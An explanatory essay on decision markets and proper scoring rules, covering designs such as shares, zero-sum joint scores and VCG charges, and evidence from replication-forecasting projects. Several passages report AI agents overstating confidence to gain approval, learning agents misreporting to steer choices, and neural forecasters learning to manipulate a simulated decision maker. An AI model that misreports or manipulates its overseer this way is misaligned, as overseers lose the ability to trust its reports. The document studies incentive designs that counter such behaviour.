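Most existing decision markets don't seem designed to give every action a chance of being taken. *Where are all the decision markets* describes MetaDAO, a platform on which startups let markets decide proposals. A proposal passes only if the market predicts that it will raise the price of the startup's token. A proposal that traders expect to lower the price has no chance of passing, so the theorem applies. Hanson's plan to reject 5% of approved changes at random doesn't have full support either, since a change that the markets don't approve still has no chance of being made.

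The theorem also assumes that traders care about the company's choice only because it affects their payments. Suppose a trader in the 90/10 market sells solar panels. By lowering the wind forecast from 0.4 to 0.33, she raises the chance that the company picks solar from 10% to 90% and loses 0.0049 on average. This is worth doing if the sale is worth more than about 0.006 to her. The weights remove the incentive to lie that comes from the scores, but not one that comes from outside the market. Craig Boutilier proposed in 2012 that a decision maker could compensate an expert who is harmed by her choice of action, but she would have to know how much the expert stands to lose.

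*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a similar conflict for an AI agent that reports its confidence before a task and needs approval to proceed. The designer scores every report against the result, but the agent also gets a reward for the task, and that reward depends on approval. Because this reward is separate from the score, weighting the score can't cancel the agent's reason to overstate its confidence.

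### Shares instead of scores

Most people who have used a prediction market have traded shares and never seen a scoring rule. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a decision market designed for them. Each share names an action and an outcome. If the decision maker takes the action and the outcome follows, the share pays $1 divided by the probability she gave to taking that action. Otherwise it pays nothing, and buyers get no refund if she takes a different action.

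Suppose the company will pick solar with probability 10%. A "solar and loss" share then pays $10 if both happen. To a trader who thinks solar has a 2/3 chance of making a loss, the share is worth 0.1 × 2/3 × $10, or about 67 cents, so she should buy if the market price is 33 cents. As in an ordinary prediction market, the share's price is the market's estimate of a probability, in this case the probability that solar would make a loss. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders who move the prices by a given amount have the same expected gain as they would under weighted scores.

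The individual payments differ, however. A trader who buys shares can't lose more than she paid, so the organiser doesn't have to worry about whether she can cover a large debt. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example with the logarithmic rule, a trader buys two shares on one action and one share on another. If the first action has a 10% chance of being taken, she can lose at most about 2.1, compared with 14.3 under weighted scores, but the organiser could lose 17.9 instead of 5.7.

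The organiser's possible loss has no limit. In an ordinary prediction market, a "profit" share and a "loss" share together cost $1 and always pay $1. Here, a "solar and profit" share and a "solar and loss" share also cost $1 together, but they pay $10 if the company picks solar and nothing if it doesn't. A trader could buy a million such pairs without moving any price. The pairs are like fairly priced lottery tickets, and no deposit the organiser made in advance would be sure to cover the payout. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying outside insurers to take the other side of these bets, which would let the decision maker choose the best-looking action more often, though they recognize that insurers would probably want a fee.

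### Training learning agents with a decision market

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) later tested a market whose traders are computer programs that learn from their scores. A decision maker chooses between two urns and wants a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Each program draws one ball from an urn, sees its color and revises the forecasts left by the program before it. The programs begin with random strategies and adjust them in whatever direction raises their scores.

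The decision maker picked the better-looking urn 90% of the time and weighted the scores. With 3 to 15 agents, the final forecasts came very close to the correct probabilities given all the balls, and were about as accurate as those of a single program that saw every ball. Adding agents didn't make training take longer, but the single program learned more slowly as it received more signals. The decision maker found a red urn less often than she could have with these forecasts, because she picked the worse-looking urn 10% of the time.

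When the decision maker always picked the better-looking urn, an agent working alone usually still learned to be accurate. In some runs, though, an agent that drew a red ball from one urn learned to report too low a probability for the other, so that she would pick the urn it knew about. This is the same lie as calling wind hopeless. No agent learned to lie this way after drawing a blue ball, although doing so would have raised its score. A blue ball makes the urn look worse, so only a large lie about the other urn would change the decision, and a small one would just lower the score. Programs that improve by small steps have trouble finding such a strategy.

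With three agents, the first learned to report too high a probability for both urns. Its forecast for an urn was scored only if the decision maker picked that urn, which tended to happen when later agents had drawn red balls from it. Suppose the first agent thinks each urn has a 1/2 chance of being red, and the only other agent will draw a ball from urn A. If the ball is red, A has a 2/3 chance of being red and the decision maker picks it. If the ball is blue, she picks the other urn. The first agent's forecast for A is therefore scored only when A has a 2/3 chance of being red, so 2/3 is its best report, provided the second agent corrects for the exaggeration.

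In the simulations, the later agents did correct for it. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the 90/10 rule, but the first agent earned much more than the others. Even if an organiser accepts this unfair division of the rewards, skipping the random choice would be risky with human traders, who don't have to find a profitable lie by small steps. In the energy market, the last trader could work out in advance exactly how far to lower the forecast for wind.

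## Ways to choose the best action without randomising

The full-support theorem applies to a market in which traders take turns forecasting the outcome of every action and earn money by improving on the last forecast. A company that changes one of these features can sometimes take the best-looking action every time, but it then gets less information or has to rely on stronger assumptions about the forecasters.

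### Paying one expert with shares

Suppose the energy company will follow the recommendation of one expert, who believes solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. If the company pays him the usual quadratic score for his forecast of the action he recommends, he does best to recommend solar. He expects -0.222 from an honest forecast for solar and -0.24 from one for wind, because solar's result is easier to predict.

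Othman and Sandholm's payment for a single expert solves this. It amounts to adding one point to the score if the project makes a profit. An expert who reports p for the action he recommends gets 2p - p^2 for a profit and -p^2 for a loss. If he believes the chance is q, he expects

2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p - q)^2.

A misreport still lowers his expected reward by (p - q)^2, but an honest report now earns him q^2 on average, which rises with the chance of a profit. He expects 0.16 from recommending wind and 0.111 from recommending solar, so he recommends wind.

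The rule gives him no reason to be honest about solar, because he would earn the same whether he put its chance at 0.39 or at zero. Theorists call such a rule *quasi-strictly proper*, meaning that honesty is optimal and that an expert strictly loses by misstating the probabilities for any action the company might take after hearing his report.

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the rule to projects with more than two possible results. If the expert reports an expected value of U and the result is worth u to the company, he receives 2Uu - U^2. An expert who really expects m earns m^2 - (U - m)^2 on average. The company must measure values from the worst possible result, so that none is negative. Otherwise he could earn an average of 9 from an action with an expected loss of 3, but only 4 from one with an expected gain of 2.

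Chen and colleagues proved that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation this way exactly when some convex function of the probabilities of the results ranks the actions as she does. Anyone who maximises expected value qualifies, because expected value is linear in the probabilities and linear functions are convex. But a parent with one ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child. The coin toss is the midpoint between those two choices, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so that parent can't get an honest recommendation this way.

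The company might also want to know how risky wind is. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved in *Decision Scoring Rules* that the company can't strictly reward honesty about anything except the expected value of the recommended action. Suppose wind will certainly earn $4 million, while solar is equally likely to earn $8 million or nothing. If an honest forecast for wind paid the expert even slightly more than one for solar, he would still recommend wind when solar's expected value was slightly above $4 million. The two honest forecasts must therefore pay the same, and so must any others with the same expected value.

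This restricts the payment for each report. For a fixed report, the expected payment is a linear function of the true probabilities, and it can never exceed what an honest report would earn. Now start from the probabilities in the report and change them without changing the expected value. What honesty earns stays the same, so the expected payment for the fixed report can't rise. It can't rise if we change the probabilities in the opposite direction either, and a linear function that rises in neither direction is flat. Apart from some extreme cases, the payment must therefore have the form

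(number of shares) × (value of the result) - (total price),

where the report fixes the number and the price, and the number is never negative. In mathematical terms, the payment is affine in the decision maker's utility.

The expert is in effect buying shares in the project. Under the rule 2Uu - U^2, he buys 2U shares for a total of U^2, and the price rises as he buys. If he thinks a share in wind is worth 0.4, he buys until the price reaches 0.4, which gives him 0.8 of a share for 0.16. His purchase reveals his estimate, and owning part of the project makes him want the best action. The company must offer the same prices whatever he recommends, or he would favor the action with the cheaper shares.

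These shares work less well with several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, no expert can be allowed to profit when the project fails, so the company can't let a pessimist bet against the project. It also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. Suppose an expert will find either that wind still has a 2/5 chance of success, as everyone thought, or that wind is hopeless and solar has a 2/5 chance. The second finding saves the company from a bad investment, but both must earn him the same. The company can still give more shares to experts whose information is likely to be useful, as long as it sets the number of shares before they report.

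A quasi-strict rule doesn't remove the incentive to mislead in a decision market, and a false forecast can stay uncorrected. In an example that Chen and Kash take from Othman and Sandholm, the market forecasts for two actions are 0.8 and 0.3, and a trader believes the chances are 0.8 and 0.75. She expects to gain about 0.20 by moving the second forecast to 0.81. A later trader who shares her beliefs would earn nothing by correcting it. Chen and Kash suggest occasionally choosing a trader at random and paying her for her own forecast without subtracting the previous forecast's score. That trader would want to correct the false forecast, but every such offer adds to the organiser's costs.

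### Scoring forecasters against each other

The company can avoid putting a value on each result if it consults at least two forecasters. In the design of Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, each forecasts every action, and the company scores only the forecasts for the action it takes. Forecaster i receives

S_i = s(p_i, y) - (the average of s(p_j, y) over the other forecasters),

where s is any strictly proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero. The company judges each action by the most favorable forecast anyone gives it, then takes the action that looks best.

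Suppose Ann and Ben both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. If both are honest, each scores zero. If Ann says wind has no chance, the company still invests in wind because of Ben's forecast, and she loses 0.16 on average. If she exaggerates solar's chance to 0.41, the company invests in solar, but she loses about 0.006 on average because Ben's forecast for solar is more accurate. Steering the company toward a more predictable action doesn't help her, since it improves Ben's score as much as hers.

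The main theorem also rules out equilibria in which both forecasters mislead the company. In an equilibrium, neither can gain by changing only their own report. Each could get zero by matching the other's report, and the two scores add up to zero, so both expect zero in equilibrium. Suppose both put solar at 0.6. If Ann switched to an honest 1/3, the company would still pick solar because of Ben's forecast, and she would gain 0.071. If both put wind at 0.3, below solar, Ann could report 0.4, the company would switch to wind, and she would gain 0.01. In every equilibrium, therefore, the company picks wind and both forecasters report its chances honestly.

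Othman and Sandholm's rule pays the expert more for a profit than for a loss, so the company has to say in advance which results it prefers. Hudson's formula treats all results alike, which helps a decision maker who can recognise a good result but can't assign a value to every possible one. Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment to a single expert can treat results alike and still guarantee the best action. Hudson proves that with several forecasters, only zero-sum scores can do both.

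Forecasts for solar don't affect the payment when the company picks wind, but very inaccurate ones can't occur in equilibrium. If Ben put solar at 0.2, Ann could gain about 0.013 by reporting just over 0.4 for solar, which would make the company switch to it. In this example, equilibrium forecasts for solar can lie anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.4. The company could reward honesty about every action by taking one the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. But even a tiny error in a forecast could then make it take a bad action.

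The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose Ben believes that solar's chance is 0.1, while Ann knows it is 1/3. If Ann reports honestly, the company picks wind, whose chance they agree on, and she gains nothing. If she exaggerates solar's chance to 0.41, the company picks solar and she expects to gain 0.049. A trader in a decision market has the same incentive to steer the company towards an action that someone else has misjudged. The assumption is more plausible for two copies of one AI model, because they have the same information.

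Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities. During training, a model could improve its score by forecasting better or by changing the simulated decision maker's choice. With ordinary scores, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decisions soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, accuracy rose both for the actions taken and over all eight, and the decisions kept getting better.

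A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate her. Scoring a model against an exact copy of itself reduced the manipulation about as much as training it where its forecasts couldn't affect her choice. Manipulation fell faster and by more when the two versions made different forecasts because training had randomly switched off parts of the network. This is some evidence that modest disagreement does no harm, though both versions came from the same model.

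In the main experiments, the simulated decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen, with better-looking actions more likely. These experiments therefore didn't test the theorem's rule of always taking the best-looking action. The results were similar when she never chose an action from the worse-looking half.

Two forecasters who both wanted solar for reasons unrelated to their scores could agree to tell the same lie, and each would still score zero. Either would gain by breaking the agreement, but the company would be relying on one of them to do so.

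### Keeping the other reports secret

A lender in a poor village often can't tell whether a borrower will repay a loan, but the borrower's neighbors may know. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) proposes paying neighbors for forecasts of repayment. The lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and it doesn't want to lend at random.

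Suppose first that it consults one neighbor and lends if she puts the chance of repayment above 0.3. It can pay her the score of her forecast minus the score that a forecast of 0.3 would have earned, and nothing if it doesn't lend. Under the quadratic rule, a neighbor who believes q and reports p above 0.3 expects

(q - 0.3)^2 - (p - q)^2.

If she believes 0.5 and reports it honestly, she expects to earn 0.04. If she believes 0.2 but reports 0.31 to get the loan approved, she expects to lose about 0.002. This method also solves the fruit importer's problem with thresholds below one half, where no constant bonus worked. As with the importer, though, every report below the threshold earns the same amount.

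With several neighbors, that gap can disappear. Suppose the lender averages three forecasts and lends if the average is above 0.5. If two neighbors report 0.7 and 0.6, the third gets the loan approved by reporting anything above 0.2, so the lender scores her against a forecast of 0.2. If the others report 0.9 and 0.8, it makes the loan whatever she reports and scores her against a forecast of zero. All three report at the same time, so she doesn't know which case she is in. As long as the others might get the loan approved without her, any report she makes could count, and honesty is her only best policy. York and colleagues call this condition a "grain of no veto". (They use the logarithmic score, but the quadratic version is simpler and still works when the threshold is zero.)

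A forecaster's uncertainty about the other reports serves the same purpose as the random draw in a decision market with full support, but the last trader in a decision market has no such uncertainty.

The condition is harder to meet when the lender is cautious. If it weights the forecasts equally and requires a 90% chance of repayment, it needs at least 11 neighbors, because with ten a single report of zero could block any loan. The incentive is also weak when nearly everyone distrusts the borrower, since the lender will rarely make the loan and score the forecasts.

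The method fails when the lender can afford only some of the loans. In an example from York and colleagues, the lender can make only one loan, to, say, a baker or a tailor. Three neighbors put the baker's chance of repaying at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and the tailor's at 0.4, 0.85 and 0.4. The averages are 0.57 and 0.55, so the baker gets the loan, and the second neighbor's expected payoff is 0.07. If she falsely reports that the baker has no chance of repaying, the tailor gets the loan and her expected payoff rises to 0.17.

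For this case they adapt a method from auction theory, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG. Each neighbor receives a third of a point if the borrower repays, which is a share of the result. She also pays a charge if her report changes who gets the loan. The other two neighbors' forecasts add up to 1.3 for the baker and 0.8 for the tailor, so switching the loan to the tailor costs the second neighbor a third of the difference, or 0.167. Assuming the lender always makes one loan, she compares:

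- Honesty, which gets the baker the loan and earns her 0.4/3, or 0.133.
- Calling the baker hopeless, which gets the tailor the loan and earns her 0.85/3 - 0.167, or 0.117.

A forecaster's expected earnings equal the honest average forecast for the borrower who gets the loan, given the others' reports, minus an amount she can't affect, so she wants the lender to choose the borrower for whom that average is higher. A small lie lowers her expected earnings only if it might change the decision, so this method also depends on her not knowing the other reports.

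Both methods are open to collusion. Neighbors who share what they know beforehand can work out which of their reports will matter. Under VCG, two neighbors who want to help the tailor can both report 1 for him and 0 for the baker. Neither neighbor's report then changes the result on its own, so neither pays a charge.

Both methods also assume that a neighbor wouldn't change her mind if she saw the other reports. Suppose she puts a borrower's chance of repaying at 0.5, but another neighbor knows whether he will repay, and the lender lends only if that neighbor vouches for him. The lender will then score the first neighbor's forecast only when the borrower repays, so her best report is 1. The first program in the urn simulation learned to exaggerate for the same reason. Neighbors probably know different things about a borrower, which is why a lender would ask several of them.

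### Compensating an expert who cares about the decision

An expert may also care which action is taken, like the trader who sells solar panels. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but he is related to the owner of the hall. Wherever she holds the ceremony, everyone will see whether it rains, so every forecast resolves and she doesn't need to randomise.

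Suppose the mayor will book the hall if the forecast is above 0.4, and the booking is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster, who believes the chance of rain is 0.3. Reporting 0.41 instead of 0.3 lowers his expected quadratic score by 0.012 but gains him 0.1 from the booking. The mayor can remove this incentive by deducting 0.1 from his pay whenever she books the hall. His total benefit, including the booking, then equals his quadratic score, so he should report 0.3. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal has this form, a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision.

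The mayor doesn't have to announce her threshold in advance. She can promise to deduct whatever her decision is worth to him. But he may refuse to take part if he thinks she will book the hall anyway. To ensure that he never does better by staying silent, she can add a flat 0.35 points to his pay. If he is honest, his expected quadratic score is at least -0.25, so he can expect at least 0.1 in total.

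The mayor may know only roughly what the booking is worth to the forecaster. Boutilier shows that if she knows each of his possible benefits to within a range of width δ, he can gain at most 2δ by lying. His lies also do her limited harm because he gains most from lying near the threshold, where she is almost indifferent between her choices. If the booking is worth 0.11 to him and she deducts 0.1, he gains by pushing the forecast over the threshold only when he believes the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.4.

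### Separating the advice from the grading

All these payments depend on an accurate record of the result. That is harder to guarantee when a language model reads advisers' written plans, chooses one and later grades it. For example, a software supplier might write in its plan that a few hours of downtime are normal, which might lead the model to count a bad outage as a success.

Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes *settlement factorization*, under which an adviser's report may influence the decision but, once the decision is fixed, may not influence the label used to pay that adviser. The label could come from hidden tests, an outside audit or the reports of other advisers. Using separate language models to advise and grade isn't enough if the grader still reads the adviser's report.

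In practice, some influence or bias will remain. Let ε be the largest difference it makes to the probability of any set of labels. For example, if independent tests would record a success 70% of the time and the actual grader records one 75% of the time, ε is 0.05. Let L be the most that changing the label can alter the payment for a given report. Della Penna proves that imperfect grading reduces the advantage of honesty over any lie by at most 2Lε.

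The bound includes a factor of 2 because grading errors can lower an honest adviser's expected pay by Lε and raise a dishonest adviser's by Lε. Suppose an adviser earns $1 for correctly calling the result of a coin flip, but the grader records yes 55% of the time. Calling yes earns 55 cents on average and calling no earns 45. The 10-cent difference equals 2Lε, so no smaller bound would hold in general.

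An adviser may also want a particular decision, as the mayor's forecaster did. If D is the most she could gain by lying to influence the decision, honesty remains optimal as long as its advantage under perfect grading is more than D + 2Lε. Suppose honest advice earns $15 more than any lie, payments vary by up to $100, ε is 0.05 and D is $8. Honesty would need an advantage of more than $18, so $15 isn't enough. Doubling all the payments would fix this, because the advantage would become $30 and the requirement $28. But if ε were 0.08, imperfect grading alone could reduce the advantage by $16, which is more than the original $15. Raising all the payments in proportion couldn't guarantee honesty, because both amounts would grow at the same rate.

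Random audits can help in that case. If the organiser uses the independent tests in a fraction a of cases, the effective ε falls to (1 - a)ε. In the first version of the example, auditing just over 30% of cases is enough, even if the payments stay the same. As with the fruit crates, an adviser must not be able to affect her own chance of being audited.

When independent tests are impossible, the organiser can grade an adviser by comparing her report with her colleagues' reports. Suppose each adviser is right about some fact 70% of the time, and the majority view guides the decision. If the organiser pays everyone according to the group's answer, an adviser's report affects her pay only when the others are evenly split. That happens about 10% of the time with 11 advisers and 0.14% of the time with 51. If the organiser instead pays her for agreeing with the majority of the others, reporting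 honestly rather than lying raises her chance of a prize by about 32 percentage points with 11 advisers and 40 with 51. Advisers could defeat this scheme by agreeing on an answer beforehand, and Della Penna leaves collusion as an open problem.

The separation doesn't get around the full-support theorem by itself, because an adviser's report can still affect which forecasts the company can score. The company needs another way to give advisers an incentive to report honestly, such as shares, joint scores or random choice. The separation then protects that incentive from biased grading.

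| Design | Number of experts | Values the organiser must know | Honesty about untaken actions | Exposure to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in the result | One; several with restrictions | Value of each result to the decision maker | Not rewarded | None with a single expert |
| Zero-sum joint scores | Two or more with the same information | None for the payment | Only large errors ruled out | A shared lie costs nothing, but each gains by breaking the agreement |
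| Secret reports, scored against a threshold | Several | The lowest acceptable chance of repayment | Rewarded if the others might get the loan approved | High if experts compare reports |
| Secret reports with VCG charges | Three or more | The lowest acceptable chance, if there is one | Rewarded if a small lie might tip the decision | High; allies can avoid the charges |
| Compensation | One | Value of each decision to the expert | No untaken forecasts, since the event resolves either way | None with a single expert |
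| Separate grading | Any number | A limit on each adviser's interest in the decision | Depends on the scoring method | High if advisers grade one another |

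## Evidence from forecasting which studies replicate

The surest way to check whether a published result is reliable is to repeat the study with new data. Replications are slow and expensive, so several projects have asked researchers to forecast which results would hold up. Two of these projects collected forecasts for more studies than anyone would replicate, so they had to decide how to reward forecasts that nobody would check.

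### A decision market for replications

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let 162 researchers bet on whether 41 social science experiments would replicate. All 41 were published in PNAS between 2015 and 2018 and used subjects recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Trading lasted two weeks in November 2021, and each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50. An automated market maker using the logarithmic rule set every study's opening price at 0.50, and spending ten tokens on a study moved its price from there to about 0.55.

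The traders knew in advance that the organisers would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. Every study therefore had some chance of replication whatever its price, as the full-support theorem requires.

Each study in the middle group had a 2/17 chance of being selected for replication, so the organisers multiplied its payout by 17/2. A correct share paid one token if the study finished in the top or bottom 12, 8.5 tokens if it was one of the two drawn from the middle, and nothing if nobody tried to replicate it. Suppose a trader thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating. A share that pays out on success is worth 0.7 tokens to her if the study finishes in the top 12 and 2/17 × 0.7 × 8.5 = 0.7 tokens if it finishes in the middle, so on average she gains nothing by moving a study from one group to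 another. If every correct share had paid one token, a share in the middle group would have been worth only 0.08 tokens to her, and traders would have had little reason to bet on studies they expected to finish there.

As usual, the weights made payments more variable. The standard deviation is 2.3 tokens for the share in the middle group and 0.46 tokens for the one in the top group. But the random choice itself did no harm, since replicating a middling study is still useful.

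The replications had 1,018 subjects on average, 3.5 times as many as the originals. A replication counted as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Ten of the top 12 studies succeeded (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%). The average prices for the two groups had been 87% and 30%, respectively. With only 12 studies in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 52% to 98% for the top group and 10% to 65% for the bottom. Holzmeister and colleagues call the difference "suggestive evidence" (p = 0.036).

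Before trading, the same 162 people had given a probability for each study in an unpaid survey. On the 26 replicated studies, the market did only slightly better than the average survey answer.

| | Market | Unpaid survey | Saying 50% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcomes | 0.505 | 0.476 | – |
| Average absolute error | 0.353 | 0.421 | 0.5 |
| Average Brier score | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.25 |

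Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll may often be good enough. The survey is also the closest the project comes to testing whether payment matters, and it suggests that these researchers gave useful answers without being paid. But the market both paid traders and let them learn from one another, so comparing it with the survey can't separate the two effects.

The market's accuracy over all 41 studies was probably worse than its accuracy in the table, because 24 of the 26 studies tested by replication had the most extreme prices. A perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a Brier score of about 0.11 on a study priced at 0.87 and a worse score of 0.25 on one priced at 0.5. The other two studies tested were drawn from the middle, and both failed to replicate, although their average price had been about 0.63.

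Those two studies were enough to preserve the traders' incentives, but they provide very little evidence about the middle group. To estimate how many of the 41 studies would replicate, we can count each of the two as 8.5 studies. The estimate is then 14 out of 41, or 34%. If one of the two had replicated, it would have been 55%, and if both had, 76%.

The payments also rewarded traders only for forecasting the recorded outcome, in this case a significant result. Holzmeister and colleagues also tried counting a study as replicated if the replication's effect fell within the range that the original study would lead us to expect. By that criterion, six of the top 12 studies and nine of the bottom 12 replicated. A small original study gives such a wide range that even a replication effect near zero can fall inside it. If traders had been betting on this criterion, they should have set quite different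 prices.

### The SCORE programme

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a much larger project, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). It aimed to estimate how likely thousands of claims in the social and behavioral sciences were to hold up. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan to forecast about 3,000 claims, in monthly rounds of about 300, and to test about 5% of them.

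Two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, collected forecasts from people. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS had people discuss each claim in groups and give probabilities in two rounds. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

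| Median (range) | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |
| Claims classified correctly | 73% (68–76%) | 68% (59–78%) |

AUC is the chance that a claim that replicated had a higher forecast than one that didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. Both teams did better than that and about as well as earlier forecasting projects.

The ranges seem to reflect different ways of combining individual forecasts. The team's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes results from 38 such methods. Chance adds a good deal more uncertainty. If a team classified 27 of 37 claims correctly (73%), the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 85%; for 25 claims (68%), it is about 51% to 80%. The two teams' medians are two claims apart, too small a difference to justify preferring either method. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, the AUC of 0.76 has a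 margin of error of about ±0.16.

SCORE completed many more than 37 replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole programme, which began with 3,900 papers. It reports that 164 papers were replicated, 49% of them successfully by the usual significance test. Mody and colleagues validated the forecasts against the 37 replications they classed as "independent, high-power". High power alone is unlikely to explain why there were so few, since 86% of the programme's replications had at least a 75% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Other comparisons used different subsets, including one described by the New York Times (2026) that checked experts' predictions against 132 replications.

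### Did feasibility bias the sample?

SCORE's organisers used random sampling to narrow the 3,900 papers to 1,500 that were eligible for replication. After that, the choice of which papers to replicate depended mostly on what was feasible. Research teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers but 35% of the completed replications, while political science fell from 14% to 9%.

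This doesn't necessarily distort forecasts. Honesty remains optimal if the chance of replication depends only on features that anyone can see by reading the papers, such as whether a study was a ten-minute online experiment or followed families for 20 years. But a forecaster has little financial reason to think hard about the 20-year study. We also can't infer much about how accurate forecasts are for expensive studies from how accurate they are for cheap ones.

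Reasons that forecasters can't see are more of a problem. For example, researchers with a solid result may be quicker to share their materials, or a replication team may give up after a disappointing pilot. We can bound the second effect because teams left only 34 of the 198 papers unfinished. If all 34 would have failed to replicate, the success rate among the 198 would be 41% instead of 49%, and a forecaster who believed 0.5 would have done best to report 0.58. If all 34 would have replicated, the rate would be 58% and her best report would have been 0.41.

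No useful limit exists for the earlier step, in which no replication team was found for nearly nine out of ten eligible papers. Tyner and colleagues point out that it is easy to think of reasons why expensive research would be more replicable than cheap research, less replicable or about the same. So selecting papers by feasibility may have biased the sample toward or against research that replicates, but nobody knows which.

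### Paying for claims that nobody replicates

Replication Markets planned to pay its traders once the replications were finished, but it wanted to reward every survey forecast without waiting. The team's paper *Replication Markets* (2020) describes this as a problem of "information elicitation without verification". The team's solution was a *surrogate scoring rule*, a method from Liu and Chen's *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018). The organiser scores each forecaster against a substitute answer made from other people's forecasts, then corrects the score for the errors in that answer.

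Suppose Nina believes a claim has an 80% chance of replicating. To make the substitute answer, the organiser picks another forecaster at random. If that forecaster reported 0.7, the organiser draws a yes with probability 0.7 and a no otherwise.

The substitute answer is often wrong. Let e1 be the chance that it is "no" when the claim would replicate, and e0 the chance that it is "yes" when the claim wouldn't. Suppose e1 is 0.2 and e0 is 0.3. If the organiser scored Nina directly against the substitute answer, her best report would be the chance of a "yes", which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

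To remove this distortion, the organiser pays

[(1 - e0) S(p, 1) - e1 S(p, 0)] / (1 - e1 - e0) if the substitute answer is yes, and
[(1 - e1) S(p, 0) - e0 S(p, 1)] / (1 - e1 - e0) if it is no.

Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.8 normally scores -0.04 for yes and -0.64 for no. With these error rates, Nina instead receives 0.2 if the substitute answer is yes and -1 if it is no. If the claim would replicate, the substitute answer is yes 80% of the time, so she expects 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 1 = -0.04. If it wouldn't, she expects 0.3 × 0.2 - 0.7 × 1 = -0.64. In both cases her expected score equals the score a real replication would have given her, so she should report 0.8.

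Like weighting by 1/r, the correction makes payments more variable. The gap between her two possible scores is 1.2 instead of 0.6. In general, the correction multiplies the gap by 1/(1 - e1 - e0), so if both error rates were 45%, the gap would be ten times as large.

### Estimating the error rates

The organiser doesn't know the error rates, but she can estimate them from how often forecasters agree. Suppose she knows that 60% of all the claims would replicate. She turns every forecast into a yes or a no by the same kind of random draw, and finds that 60% of the answers are yes. Two people's answers on the same claim are both yes 42% of the time. If the answers had nothing to do with the truth or with each other, this would happen only 36% of the time.

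Let a be the chance that someone says yes to a claim that would replicate, and b the chance that they say yes to one that wouldn't. If people's errors are independent, the extra 6 percentage points equal 0.6 × 0.4 × (a - b)^2, so a and b differ by 0.5. Since 0.6a + 0.4b must equal 0.6, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. The error rates are therefore 1 - a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, as in Nina's example.

This assumes that a is larger than b. The same percentages would appear if a were 0.4 and b were 0.9, as might happen if people reported the opposite of what they believed. To tell the two cases apart, Liu and Chen also use the share of claims on which three people all say yes. That share would be 31.8% in the honest case and 33% in the reversed one, so the organiser needs many claims to detect the difference.

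If exactly half of the claims would replicate, an organiser who doesn't know the outcomes can't distinguish forecasters who are mostly right from those who are mostly wrong. SCORE's replication rate was 49%. Liu and Chen suggest adding some questions with known answers to move the rate away from one half. An organiser could also assume that forecasters are right more often than wrong, which seems reasonable for researchers judging work in their own fields.

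The method also assumes that each forecaster's error rates and reporting strategy are the same for every claim. For replications, the assumption of independent errors seems the most doubtful, because forecasters read the same papers and may be misled by the same things.

Suppose everyone says yes whenever a claim sounds plausible. 60% of the claims do, but their plausibility has nothing to do with whether they would replicate. Any two people then always agree, and both say yes 60% of the time, so the formula gives a = 1 and b = 0, which means no errors. The organiser would treat plausibility as a perfect answer key, and a forecaster who had found a fatal flaw in a plausible study would lose by reporting it. The method does detect a cruder form of collusion, in which everyone says yes to everything, because the estimated error rates then add up to 1 and nobody gets paid.

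A related method, proxy scoring, avoids estimating error rates. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that the organiser scores each forecast directly against an estimate between 0 and 1, which she makes from other people's forecasts. But that estimate has to be right on average, so mistakes that forecasters share are a problem here too.

Liu and Chen tested surrogate scores on seven sets of human judgments and on data from a forecasting competition, where the real answers were known. The surrogate scores ranked people's reports much as the true scores did. This is evidence that surrogate scores can measure accuracy, but not that paying people based on them makes people report honestly. The Replication Markets team wrote that without the real answers it couldn't say much about whether it had found the best experts.

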